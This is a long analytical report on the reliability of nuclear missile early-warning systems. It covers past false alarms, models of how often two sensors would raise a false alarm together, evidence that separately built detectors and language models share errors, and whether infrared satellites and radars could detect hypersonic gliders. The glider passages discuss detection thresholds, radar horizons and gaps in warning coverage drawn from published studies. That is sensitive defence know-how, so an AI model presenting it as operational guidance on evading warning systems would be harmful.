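The fault on 3 June 1980 was in a small computer that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, it constantly sent messages with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and a failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and soon afterward 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon's display later listed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of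 which had supposedly landed already.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the officers had suspected an error from the start because their display boards also showed reports directly from the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. Hart and Goldwater add that the displayed numbers followed no logical pattern and differed from post to post.

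Independent sensors exposed both processing faults, but only because staff could check the sensor data without going through the faulty component. If they had seen only NORAD's processed messages, a second type of sensor would not have helped. Before the June alarm, SAC's duty officers alerted the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterward, SAC required them, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data first.

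These false alarms also made a missed attack more likely. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked, but did not answer, whether the controllers, who had dealt well with erroneous data, could have handled a real attack that followed it.

In 1995 Russian radar correctly detected a Norwegian scientific rocket, which at first resembled a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. Barrett and colleagues consider this the nearest equivalent to a missile attack conference in either country, because Russian leaders explicitly considered a nuclear response. An infrared satellite with a view of the launch would have detected a real rocket plume, making the mistake more convincing. As in the Kuril case, the error was in judging what the rocket was for.

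Neither type of sensor corrected a mistake by the other in time to affect the decision in any of the five alarms. The argument for slower retraining relies on such corrections. Many may well have occurred among the 993 possible threats that staff dealt with in display conferences, but NORAD's published counts don't include what resolved those threats.

### How often would both sensors raise a false alarm at once?

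Marsh used the conference counts to estimate this. She treated the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms that arrive at random, about once a year, and assumed that alarms on different sensors are independent. For the United States to launch by mistake under a both-sensors rule, a second false alarm must begin while the first is still unresolved. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes and the launch order takes at least three to carry out, which leaves 27 minutes for the two alarms to coincide. The probability that another alarm follows within that time is

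27 ÷ (365 × 24 × 60) = 0.000051.

At one alarm a year, a double alarm would happen about once in 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, with a nine-minute window, it would happen once in 58,400 years. If one sensor's alarm were enough to justify a launch, the expected wait might be as short as a year. Marsh considered the first two estimates pessimistic because her method counts two alarms on the same type of sensor as a double alarm.

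Her assumption that false alarms arrive at random is more doubtful. The faulty chip produced false displays on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. If alarms arrived at random, averaging one a year, the chance of another within three days would be less than 1 percent, but faults tend to recur until someone repairs them. An outdated detector would likewise repeat the same mistake on every similar event until its next update.

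A single fault can also make both sensors appear to report an attack. Six minutes into the alarm of 3 June, SAC's display showed an additional 2,020 missiles, attributed to the early-warning radars. If even one false alarm in 1,000 affected both sensors, Marsh's estimate of 19,467 years would fall to about 950.

### How the rule loosens in a crisis

All these estimates assume that staff insist on agreement between the sensors. Blair, in a 1993 book that Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (information on whether an enemy was likely to attack). Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. Both sensors therefore had to agree in calm periods, when intelligence gave no warning of attack, but in a crisis, when intelligence was already positive, either sensor alone was enough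 under the same procedure.

NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor outage might be sabotage. According to Blair, NORAD would have counted such an outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive indication of attack. Taken literally, these rules would have allowed a high-confidence assessment even when no sensor had detected a missile.

In the earlier example with one stale detector, this change of rule cuts missed attacks from 31 percent to 0.6 percent but makes false alarms about 1,100 times as likely. Planners who used the calm rule to choose a retraining interval would have planned for the wrong conditions, and a crisis might begin long after the last update.

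There is a reasonable case for requiring less evidence when an attack has become more likely, but giving intelligence the same weight as a detector report is a strong assumption. In the earlier example, a report from a fresh detector multiplies the odds of an attack by 980. An intelligence warning should count equally only if it raises the odds about as much, and warnings based on political tension alone probably don't.

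Blair was describing Cold War practice, and there is no public confirmation that NORAD still combines its evidence in this way.

Russia also appears to rely less on two sensors in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, who says a satellite signal normally plays an important part in activating Kazbek, the communication system that carries the leaders' orders, though it might matter less if Russia had put its forces on high alert. The warning system can also transmit a "missile attack" signal based on radar data alone, although the criteria for identifying targets may then be stricter and the tracking time longer. Podvig adds that Russian doctrine allows leaders in a crisis to consider a first strike if key parts of the warning or command system come under attack.

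### Barrett and colleagues' model

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify the rules for both calm periods and crises. In their model, a mistaken launch happens only if a false indication of attack is promoted to the level of a missile attack conference and a leader then decides to launch. In calm periods, an event can be promoted to that level only if it has reached a threat assessment conference, but in a crisis, it can be promoted from a display conference if staff fail to resolve it in time.

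The model assumes that the time staff need to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. The chance that an alarm is still open when the time for a decision runs out is then

P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y),

where w is the time available and y is the average time needed. The most likely value of y in the model is 3.5 minutes. For the United States in a crisis, the most likely value of w is 20.25 minutes if the supposed attack comes from intercontinental missiles and 3.25 minutes if it comes from submarines. With these values, staff fail to resolve 0.3 percent of false alarms about intercontinental missiles in time, and 40 percent of those about submarine missiles.

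At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 display conferences. If all of them concerned submarine missiles, about eight would remain unresolved. If all concerned intercontinental missiles, the chance of even one remaining unresolved would be about 6 percent.

The formula also suggests how an outdated detector could do harm. Doubling the number of false alarms about intercontinental missiles doubles the number left unresolved, but doubling the average time needed to resolve them, from 3.5 to seven minutes, multiplies the unresolved number by 18. Staff might well need longer to dismiss a machine-learned detector's alarm if they couldn't find out what had triggered it.

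If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the extra time for checking warnings would reduce the model's median annual probability of a mistaken launch from 0.9 to 0.3 percent.

These estimates depend heavily on a few inputs. Barrett and colleagues use alarm rates from 1977 to 1983, assume those rates have not changed much since, and treat the Russian system as equivalent to the American one. They found no past case for estimating how likely a leader is to launch on a false alarm in a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian rocket, and that single decision not to launch gives an average launch probability of one third. This is surely too high for any real leader, though it's hard to say what number should replace it. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm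 in calm periods, the median falls to 0.3 percent.

### From old hardware to learned detectors

The past false alarms are good evidence that a warning system should give staff a way to get each sensor's data without going through the component they are checking, and time to use it. Both requirements would apply equally to machine-learned detectors.

Past false alarms are weaker evidence about how easily people would recognise a learned detector's mistakes. The false data of June 1980 included missiles that had supposedly already landed, though no one had noticed any impacts. An outdated detector's false alarm would come from a real sensor signal that resembled a missile closely enough to be classified as one, probably with a plausible launch point and heading. The lack of a detection from the other sensor might still expose the error, but officers would no longer have nonsensical numbers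 to alert them.

The record contains almost no evidence about missed attacks. Hart and Goldwater describe the older system comparing satellite data with the infrared signatures of Soviet missiles seen before, so it too could become outdated. Foreign tests of new missiles must sometimes have made that comparison harder. But staff called conferences about signals they had received, so a launch that the sensors missed would not appear in the conference counts.

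Even for false alarms, the absence of a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war rule out only annual probabilities above 8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. NORAD's counts cover seven years in which nobody called a missile attack conference. By the same method, they rule out only annual probabilities of such a conference above 35 percent.

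One part of the record does support less frequent updates, because it shows that work on a warning system can itself cause false alarms, a premise of the argument for slower retraining. The November 1979 alarm happened while NORAD was testing new computers, and the 6 June 1980 alarm happened while it was trying to reproduce a fault from three days earlier. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, NORAD's remedy was to build a separate test facility in Colorado Springs, where engineers could develop and test software away from the live system.

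Hart and Goldwater were at least as worried about changes that came too slowly. NORAD's computer system was conceived in 1968 but did not enter operation until 1979. They wrote that most such equipment bought under the normal purchasing rules was functionally obsolete before anyone used it, and they wanted Congress to exempt missile warning from those rules.

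## When do separately built detectors fail on the same event?

Both earlier estimates of how often two detectors would raise a false alarm together, the one with invented error rates and Marsh's from the conference counts, assumed that the detectors fail independently. A common reason for assuming this is that different people would build the detectors separately and would have no reason to repeat each other's mistakes. Software engineers once had the same hope for N-version programming, a method from the 1970s in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other and the system acts on a vote among the results. Research on why such programs fail together helps explain how two missile detectors might do so.

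### Some events are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately developed programs don't fail independently, even if the teams never influence each other. In their model, every input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that programmers might have written would fail on x. For a missile detector, an input is a single event, such as a particular rocket launch in particular weather.

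On any one event, two separately built detectors fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which event will come next. The overall probability that both fail is therefore the average of θ(x)² across all events, which works out as

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

If the detectors failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only the first term. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from event to event, and it is zero only if every event is equally hard. Otherwise, one detector's failure suggests that the event is hard, so the other detector is more likely to fail too.

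Suppose that each of two detectors fails with probability 0.001 on 95 percent of events and with probability 0.5 on the other 5 percent, the hard events. Each detector then fails on 2.6 percent of events overall. If their failures were independent across all events, both would fail on one event in 1,485. If their failures are independent only within each group, both fail on one event in 80, about 19 times as often, and nearly all of these joint failures occur on the hard events. When one detector fails, the other has a 48 percent chance of failing too.

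The failure rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether detectors fail independently. Two detectors that each failed on 2.6 percent of every type of event would fail independently, while two much better detectors might fail on nearly all the same events. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations of programs, the average program failed on only two inputs in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, a vote among five would have reduced the failure rate below one in a billion, but reaching that rate took 17 programs because a few inputs were harder than the rest.

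A detector that has not been updated may be as good as ever on old missiles but nearly useless on a new one. As its average error rate rises, the variance in that rate across missiles may rise too, so a calculation that assumes the detectors fail independently becomes less accurate the longer they go without retraining.

### When two methods find different events hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, each with its own difficulty for every event. If the methods are A and B, then

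P(both fail) = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if events that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. It is zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and negative if A's hard events tend to be easy for B. With a negative covariance, the detectors would fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

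The claim that an event which misleads one detector, infrared or radar, will seldom mislead the other is a claim that the covariance is small or negative. The next table keeps the error rates from the last example and changes only how many of the infrared detector's hard events are also hard for the radar detector.

| Infrared detector's hard events that are also hard for radar | Both detectors fail | Compared with independence |
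|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 80 | 19 times as often |
| Half | 1 in 159 | 9 times as often |
| One in ten | 1 in 772 | Twice as often |
| One in 20 | 1 in 1,485 | The same |
| None | 1 in 19,600 | One-thirteenth as often |

Because the two sensors rely on different physics, the overlap could plausibly be well below one half. With no overlap, the case for relying on the second sensor would be even stronger than under independence. But the overlap has to be quite small before independence is a safe assumption. Even at one in ten, when most events that are hard for one detector are not hard for the other, joint failures are twice as frequent as they would be if the detectors failed independently.

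Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, considered systems that measure the same thing by different physical principles, such as an aircraft with several kinds of altimeter. They accept that different physics makes the sensors less likely to break down together, but doubt that it makes design faults in the processing software independent, since the developers of each system may struggle with the same situations. In the Kuril case of 1980, for example, the hard part for both infrared and radar software would have been judging where the missiles were going.

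They conclude that any claim of low correlation needs positive evidence. The covariance can be negative. Littlewood and Miller calculated a negative value from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived. The covariance was positive in data from a more natural experiment by Knight and Leveson.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

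In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students each write a missile-defence program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to apply 15 geometric conditions to simulated radar echoes and decide whether the object was a threat that justified launching an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

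Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above that prediction.

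For a system with two detectors, the results for individual pairs are more informative than the total. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed on all of those inputs. Chance alone would probably have produced no overlap. Programs 6 and 14, also from different universities, each failed more than 1,100 times but failed together only three times, close to what would be expected by chance. Some pairs therefore provided excellent backup and others none, and the programs' individual failure rates did not show which pairs would do so.

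Some shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one hypothesis, that ordinary testing catches unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, recertification testing might make each detector more reliable but leave many of the mistakes they share.

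Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They blamed the result on a "casual programming process", light testing and a problem too small to allow much diversity. They said they had used better methods in their own six-program experiment and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

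Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the critics had published no test of whether failures in their own experiment were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since developed 20 programs by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group ran 921,000 tests and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This seems to settle the main dispute, though all the university experiments used small programs, mostly written by students.

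Additional versions can still reduce failures when their errors are correlated. Among Knight and Leveson's programs, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three programs that voted. Correlation made the improvement smaller than the theory of independent failures predicted.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million trials, at least two versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages whose failure patterns they could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from a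 single geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. It was most effective against mistakes that few versions made. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Those 419 failures were probably due to the shared geometric mistake, which voting can't correct if most versions in the group make it.

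These experiments resemble missile warning more in subject than in structure. All the programs received the same data, so they are more like two detectors on one radar than a radar and a satellite. A person or an AI agent also wrote the rules they followed, whereas a learned detector's rules come from examples. Knight and Leveson counted an error in any of 241 intermediate and final results as a failure, so their totals don't separate needless interceptor launches from missed threats.

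### Separately trained models

Recent studies have found similar overlap in the errors of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Training models to be more accurate may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

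Their measure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It does not carry over directly to missile detectors. If detectors can answer only "threat" or "no threat", two that are wrong about the same event must give the same answer. For missile warning, the useful figure is how often both detectors are wrong about the same event.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three language models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes most forecasters wrong together, but the higher figure for the models suggests that they also share biases.

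A majority vote can reject a correct answer when several models make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The vote did worse because the models that failed tended to choose the same plausible wrong answer.

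Comparison with language models is unfavourable to the second sensor because the models learn from overlapping collections of text and, in these tests, were all given the same questions. An infrared detector and a radar detector would learn from different kinds of measurement, although both would depend on the same limited history of missile launches. The studies are therefore good evidence that separate companies and separate training are not enough to produce independent errors, but weak evidence about how much different sensors would help.

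Detectors for different sensors can also start from the same existing model. Infrared training images are scarce, and *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested infrared detectors first trained on ordinary colour photographs and then adapted. If contractors built both missile detectors from one such model, the two might inherit some of the same weaknesses. This is a reason to ask contractors which model they started from, although no shared starting model has been reported in missile warning.

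### Different sensors under changed conditions

The best public evidence on different sensors comes from self-driving cars, which use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Bad weather changes what each of these sensors detects.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that, without further assumptions, showing that a car is safe enough would take more than a billion hours of driving, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. If errors by different sensors are roughly independent, engineers can test each sensor separately and need far less driving. The paper's example is that bad weather affects a camera but has little effect on radar, while stray metal objects can mislead radar but not a camera. Supporters of the second sensor could make much the same argument for less retraining.

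It also notes that in fog a camera may miss a real object while lidar reports one that isn't there, because lidar pulses reflect off particles in the air. One cause can therefore disturb both sensors without producing the same error in each. Likewise, in missile warning, a shared disturbance removes the protection of a second sensor only if it makes both detectors miss the same attack or both raise an alarm about the same harmless event.

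Some experiments support this optimism. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025), systems that included radar performed better than others in fog and snow, while one that combined camera and lidar became much less accurate in rain and snow. When the experimenters simulated the complete loss of forward lidar data, the system still used the camera and radar to detect every object in their example.

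*RAF* (2026) found less protection. It reports that in severe weather lidar and radar can both lose so much signal that only a few points remain on each object. Adding a camera to existing lidar and radar systems improved them in normal weather but gave little benefit in bad weather, and sometimes made them worse.

The way researchers set up a test can also produce a favourable result. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) added simulated fog and rain to camera and lidar data but left the radar data unchanged, partly because radar is robust in such weather and partly because no validated model existed of how weather degrades it. The assumption that weather does not affect radar may be nearly true for cars, but this kind of test cannot detect events in which weather makes radar and another sensor fail together.

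*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) measured how correlated neural networks' errors are and found that networks trained on the same sensor's data did not generally have the low correlation that safety arguments need. As a simple substitute for different sensors, it also gave networks views of three-dimensional handwritten digits from different directions, and concluded that independence should not be assumed even then. By its own account, the findings do not directly apply to sensors as different as a camera and a radar.

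The driving results are more relevant to missile warning than the language model results, because they involve different physical signals and abnormal conditions. But a car's sensors observe the same object at the same moment and at short range, while an infrared satellite and a warning radar observe different stages of a missile's flight. Weather and road clutter also differ from an adversary's deliberate efforts to make a missile hard to detect. The driving studies show that sensors that rely on different physics can reduce shared failures, but they don't give a figure that a planner could use for satellites and radars.

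### What correlation does to each error

Let j be the probability that both detectors are wrong about the same event. The both-sensors rule raises a false alarm on a harmless launch with probability j, and the either-sensor rule misses an attack with probability j. Each rule protects well against one type of error because j is normally small, but correlation between the detectors' errors weakens that protection by making j larger.

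The other two error rates fall instead as more of the detectors' errors coincide. Under the both-sensors rule, the combined miss rate is m₁ + m₂ − j, where m₁ and m₂ are the detectors' own miss rates and j is the rate at which both miss the same event. The false alarm rate under the either-sensor rule has the same form.

In the earlier example, two stale detectors each flagged one harmless launch in 100 and missed 30 percent of attacks. The next table compares independent failures with strongly correlated ones. In the correlated case, half of each detector's false alarms come from launches that also trigger the other, and 29 percent of attacks use a new missile that looks harmless to both.

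| Two stale detectors | Independent failures | Correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, both-sensors rule | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| False alarms, either-sensor rule | 1 in 50 | 1 in 67 |
| Missed attacks, both-sensors rule | 51% | 31% |
| Missed attacks, either-sensor rule | 9% | 29% |
| Attacks on which the detectors disagree | 42% | 2% |

**False alarms under the both-sensors rule** become 50 times as frequent. At 1,000 harmless launches a year, the system would go from one false alarm in ten years to five a year. A much weaker correlation would still be serious. If the failures were independent, one in 100 of a detector's false alarms would coincide with a false alarm from the other. If the share were one in ten, the system would raise a false alarm every year. (Maintenance engineers use a similar quantity, the common-cause fraction, for equipment that breaks down together.)

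A summary figure could obscure this. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) divides the improvement that redundancy achieves by the improvement expected if failures were independent. For false alarms in the correlated case, the result is 51 percent, which looks like a moderate shortfall. The figure is that high because going from one false alarm in 100 to one in 200 removes half of them, but nuclear warning depends on removing nearly all the rest.

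Correlated failures also make agreement between the detectors weaker evidence of an attack. In the invented crisis, where one launch in 1,000 is an attack, the probability of attack is 7 percent after an alarm from one stale detector. After alarms from two, it is 83 percent if the detectors fail independently, but only 12 percent if their failures are correlated. Officers who believed the sensors were independent would be far too confident that an attack was under way.

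Under the both-sensors rule, correlated failures lower the share of missed attacks from 51 to 31 percent, because a miss by the second detector changes nothing when the first has already missed. The rule never protected against misses, so correlation doesn't remove any protection. However, correlation also makes it less likely that one detector will report an attack the other misses. Such a split doesn't produce a high-confidence assessment, but it gives staff a reason to investigate. It happens in 42 percent of attacks when failures are independent and in only 2 percent when they are correlated. With correlated failures, neither detector reports anything in 29 percent of attacks.

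Disagreement is also useful before a war, because if an adversary tested a new missile and only one detector recognised it, engineers would learn that the other needed retraining. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends using disagreement between a car's sensors as a continuous signal of how reliable they are. This method can't detect a failure that both sensors share. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes the same problem when comparing detection rates, since a difference near zero may mean that both sensors succeed or that both fail. If the Space Force retrained its detectors only when they disagreed, it might therefore not update them when both had become outdated in the same way.

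The share of attacks missed under the either-sensor rule rises from 9 to 29 percent, about the same as for one stale detector alone. This matters most for the first alert and for the looser Cold War procedure, which let one sensor's report justify high confidence in a crisis. Neither the first alert nor that procedure would help against a missile that both detectors mistook for something harmless.

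*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives general limits for any system that combines detectors' votes. Such a system can't be right more often than at least one detector is right, and it should be right at least as often as all of them are right at once. For attacks in this example, those limits are 91 and 49 percent if the detectors fail independently, but 71 and 69 percent if their failures are correlated. With independent failures, a planner can recognise many more attacks by accepting either sensor's report instead of requiring both, but will also get more false alarms. With correlated failures, the same change gains only about two percentage points, and recognising the remaining attacks would require better detectors or another source of information.

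## What would a new missile type do to the infrared and radar detectors?

A real new missile might be obvious to one sensor and hidden from the other, or visible to both but on an unfamiliar path, whereas the last set of examples assumed that it looked harmless to both detectors. The best-studied case is the hypersonic glide vehicle. A rocket lifts it like an ordinary warhead, but it then flies most of the way through the upper atmosphere and can change course. NORAD's commander told the Senate in March 2026 that Russia has fielded intercontinental missiles that carry one, the Avangard, and that China aims to field them too (Guillot, 2026, *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force*).

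### The flight of a glider

*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulates a glider modelled on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. In the simulation, a converted intercontinental missile launches the glider. After the rocket burns out, the glider coasts above the atmosphere, falls back into it and pulls up into nearly level flight. The glide begins 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 kilometres and 6.1 kilometres per second.

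Air resistance then slows it down. For a straight glide, their equations of motion reduce approximately to

v² = gR − (gR − v₀²) × e^(2x ÷ (R × L/D)),

where v is the speed after a glide of distance x, v₀ is the starting speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the distance from the Earth's centre, and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, which they set at 2.6. After 5,000 kilometres of glide, the speed is down to about 4.1 kilometres per second. A slower glider needs denser air to hold it up, so by then it has sunk to about 40 kilometres. It hits a target 8,100 kilometres from the launch site about 26 minutes after launch, slightly sooner than a warhead on the usual high arc.

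### How bright is it?

The satellites would easily detect the launch, because intercontinental gliders use the same large rockets as other intercontinental missiles. An ordinary warhead then coasts through space at about room temperature or below. But friction with the air heats a glider to more than 1,000°C in Tracy and Wright's model, and the satellites might detect its glow.

They compared the glow with the sensitivity of two generations of satellites. The United States first deployed the older generation, the Defense Support Program (DSP), in the 1970s. The sensitivity of the newer generation, SBIRS, is secret, so they used a 2004 American Physical Society study of a similar sensor. The glow of a glider that started at 6 kilometres per second stayed above the DSP threshold for 19 minutes, or about three quarters of the glider's maximum range, and above the SBIRS-like threshold for nearly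 the whole glide. They cautioned that DSP satellites view the polar regions at a poor angle, which could halve the signal. Missiles flying between Russia and the United States would cross those regions.

Candler and Leyva (2022) challenged these results in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission From a Generic Hypersonic*, using a more detailed simulation of the airflow. They calculated that the earlier model had in effect tilted the glider only 5.5 degrees to the oncoming air, which would not produce enough lift to keep it up. The glider needs about 14 degrees, and at that angle its body shelters the upper surface, which faces the satellites. They also found that the heating formula overestimated temperatures.

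The table gives the brightness of a glider at 6 kilometres per second, in kilowatts per steradian (the power it radiates in a given direction).

| | DSP's infrared band | SBIRS-like band |
|---|---|---|
| Faintest source the satellite can reliably detect | 20 | 6 |
| Tracy and Wright's glider | 43 | About 370 |
| Candler and Leyva's glider, same altitude | 4.9 | 29 |
| Candler and Leyva's glider, corrected altitude of 57 km | 3.0 | 22 |

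By these figures, DSP satellites would not detect the glide at all, so the 19-minute estimate no longer looks reliable. SBIRS would still detect it. Replying in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission from a Generic Hypersonic*, Tracy and Wright (2023) welcomed the new data and pointed out that their conclusion about SBIRS still held. It probably holds for most of an intercontinental flight. A straight line through two of Candler and Leyva's values suggests that the glider's infrared signal would fall below the SBIRS-like threshold when it slowed to about 3.6 kilometres per second. On an 8,100-kilometre flight, the glider would still be going faster than that when it began its final dive.

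Tracy and Wright accept that gliders are much dimmer than rocket plumes, but they seem right to argue that a glider's brightness should be compared with the faintest source a satellite can detect. Pentagon officials have made gliders sound harder to detect. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) quotes Mike Griffin, a former under secretary of defense, who said that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what American satellites in geostationary orbit normally track.

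But a satellite can pick up a source without the software recognising it as a missile. According to a description cited by Tracy and Wright, DSP processing separates signals from noise, links them into tentative tracks, tests those tracks against set criteria, and only then determines the launch point and missile type. A glider's track would fit badly with examples of ballistic missiles because it would begin far from any launch site and last perhaps 16 minutes, several times as long as a rocket burns. By Candler and Leyva's figures, it would also be at least 45 times fainter than a large rocket's plume. A filter trained to remove faint tracks that don't behave like rockets might well remove the glider's track.

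### When would radar detect it?

A ground radar can't detect an object below its horizon. The straight-line distance to an object at altitude h, at the moment it rises into view, is

d = √(2Rh + h²),

where R is now the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. For a warhead at 1,200 kilometres, near the top of its arc, the distance is about 4,090 kilometres. For a glider at 40 kilometres, it is 715 kilometres. On an 8,100-kilometre flight, a radar beside the target could therefore track a ballistic warhead for about the last 13 minutes but a glider, at about 4 kilometres per second, for only three.

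Three minutes is a high estimate. If the radar's lowest beam points three degrees above the horizon, it first detects the glider at about 455 kilometres, which leaves less than two minutes. Tracy and Wright put the detection distance at no more than "a few hundred kilometers". They add that the hot, electrically charged gas around a glider might change how strongly the glider reflects radar.

The glider would come into the radar's view about 23 minutes after launch. In Blair's timeline, the president gives the order to respond at about 17 minutes, and according to Marsh the order takes at least three minutes to carry out. That would leave almost no time to act on radar confirmation.

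A radar further forward could do much better. If a glider passed directly over it at an altitude of 50 kilometres, the radar could follow it early in the glide for 800 kilometres on either side, or nearly five minutes in all. But the radars' locations are public, and a glider can steer around them. Avoiding every radar would reduce the glider's speed and range, because turning uses up lift, but staying 800 kilometres from one radar might not take much of a detour.

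Over-the-horizon radars are an exception to the calculation. They detect objects beyond the direct line of sight, most often by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere. Guillot lists them among NORAD's established priorities. These radars might provide an early second phenomenology against gliders, but they are less dependable at high latitudes, where the upper atmosphere is often disturbed.

Without such a radar, staff could misread the lack of a radar detection. In the invented crisis, the probability of attack fell from 50 percent to 2 percent when an up-to-date radar detector found nothing. If the suspected missile were a glider still below the radar's horizon, the radar would detect nothing whether or not the attack was real, so the probability should stay at 50 percent. Staff who interpreted the lack of a detection as they would for a ballistic missile would be wrongly reassured.

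Gliders also make false alarms harder to dismiss. When every plausible attack was ballistic, staff could reject a mistaken infrared report once the radars had detected nothing at the expected time. If the report might be of a glider, they have to wait much longer to rule it out. The rule requiring detection by both sensors would still block a high-confidence assessment. But if commanders relaxed the rule for gliders to avoid missing them, they would lose the radar's protection against infrared mistakes.

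The danger is smaller in a large attack, because hundreds of ordinary missiles would presumably accompany the gliders and both sensors would detect those missiles. The gliders would matter most in a small attack or in an opening strike on command posts and warning radars.

### Predicting the wrong path

After detecting a launch, the warning system has to estimate where the missile is going. Software that assumes ballistic flight could get this badly wrong for a glider.

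In Tracy and Wright's model, the rocket turns sharply towards the horizontal while it is still burning, and the glider re-enters the atmosphere before it has travelled 3,100 kilometres. A warhead without lift on the same path would land perhaps halfway to a target 8,100 kilometres away. If the missile came from Russia over the pole, the software might predict an impact in the Arctic Ocean. Staff could then mistake a real attack for a test and rule it out at the discrimination step.

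The software might instead recognise the rocket and assume its usual high arc. The predicted target could then be roughly right, but the predicted path would be wrong. About 15 minutes after launch, a ballistic warhead would be more than 1,200 kilometres up, whereas the glider would be below 50 kilometres. If radar operators used the prediction to decide where to search, they would search empty space. A radar can usually also run a general search, but the power and time it spends on the predicted path leave less for the rest of the sky.

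In this arrangement, which engineers call cueing, an infrared mistake causes a radar miss even though the radar and its detector are working properly. Cueing is useful when the prediction is right, because a radar pointed at the right place can pick up a weaker echo. The planned satellites also rely on cueing. According to the Congressional Research Service, those with a wide view will direct more sensitive ones with a narrower view, which can then guide interceptors.

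Retraining or reprogramming could correct both predictions. The software would need to treat some launches that seem headed for the Arctic as possible glider attacks, which would probably cause more false alarms about genuine tests.

### Orbital weapons, flatter paths and cruise missiles

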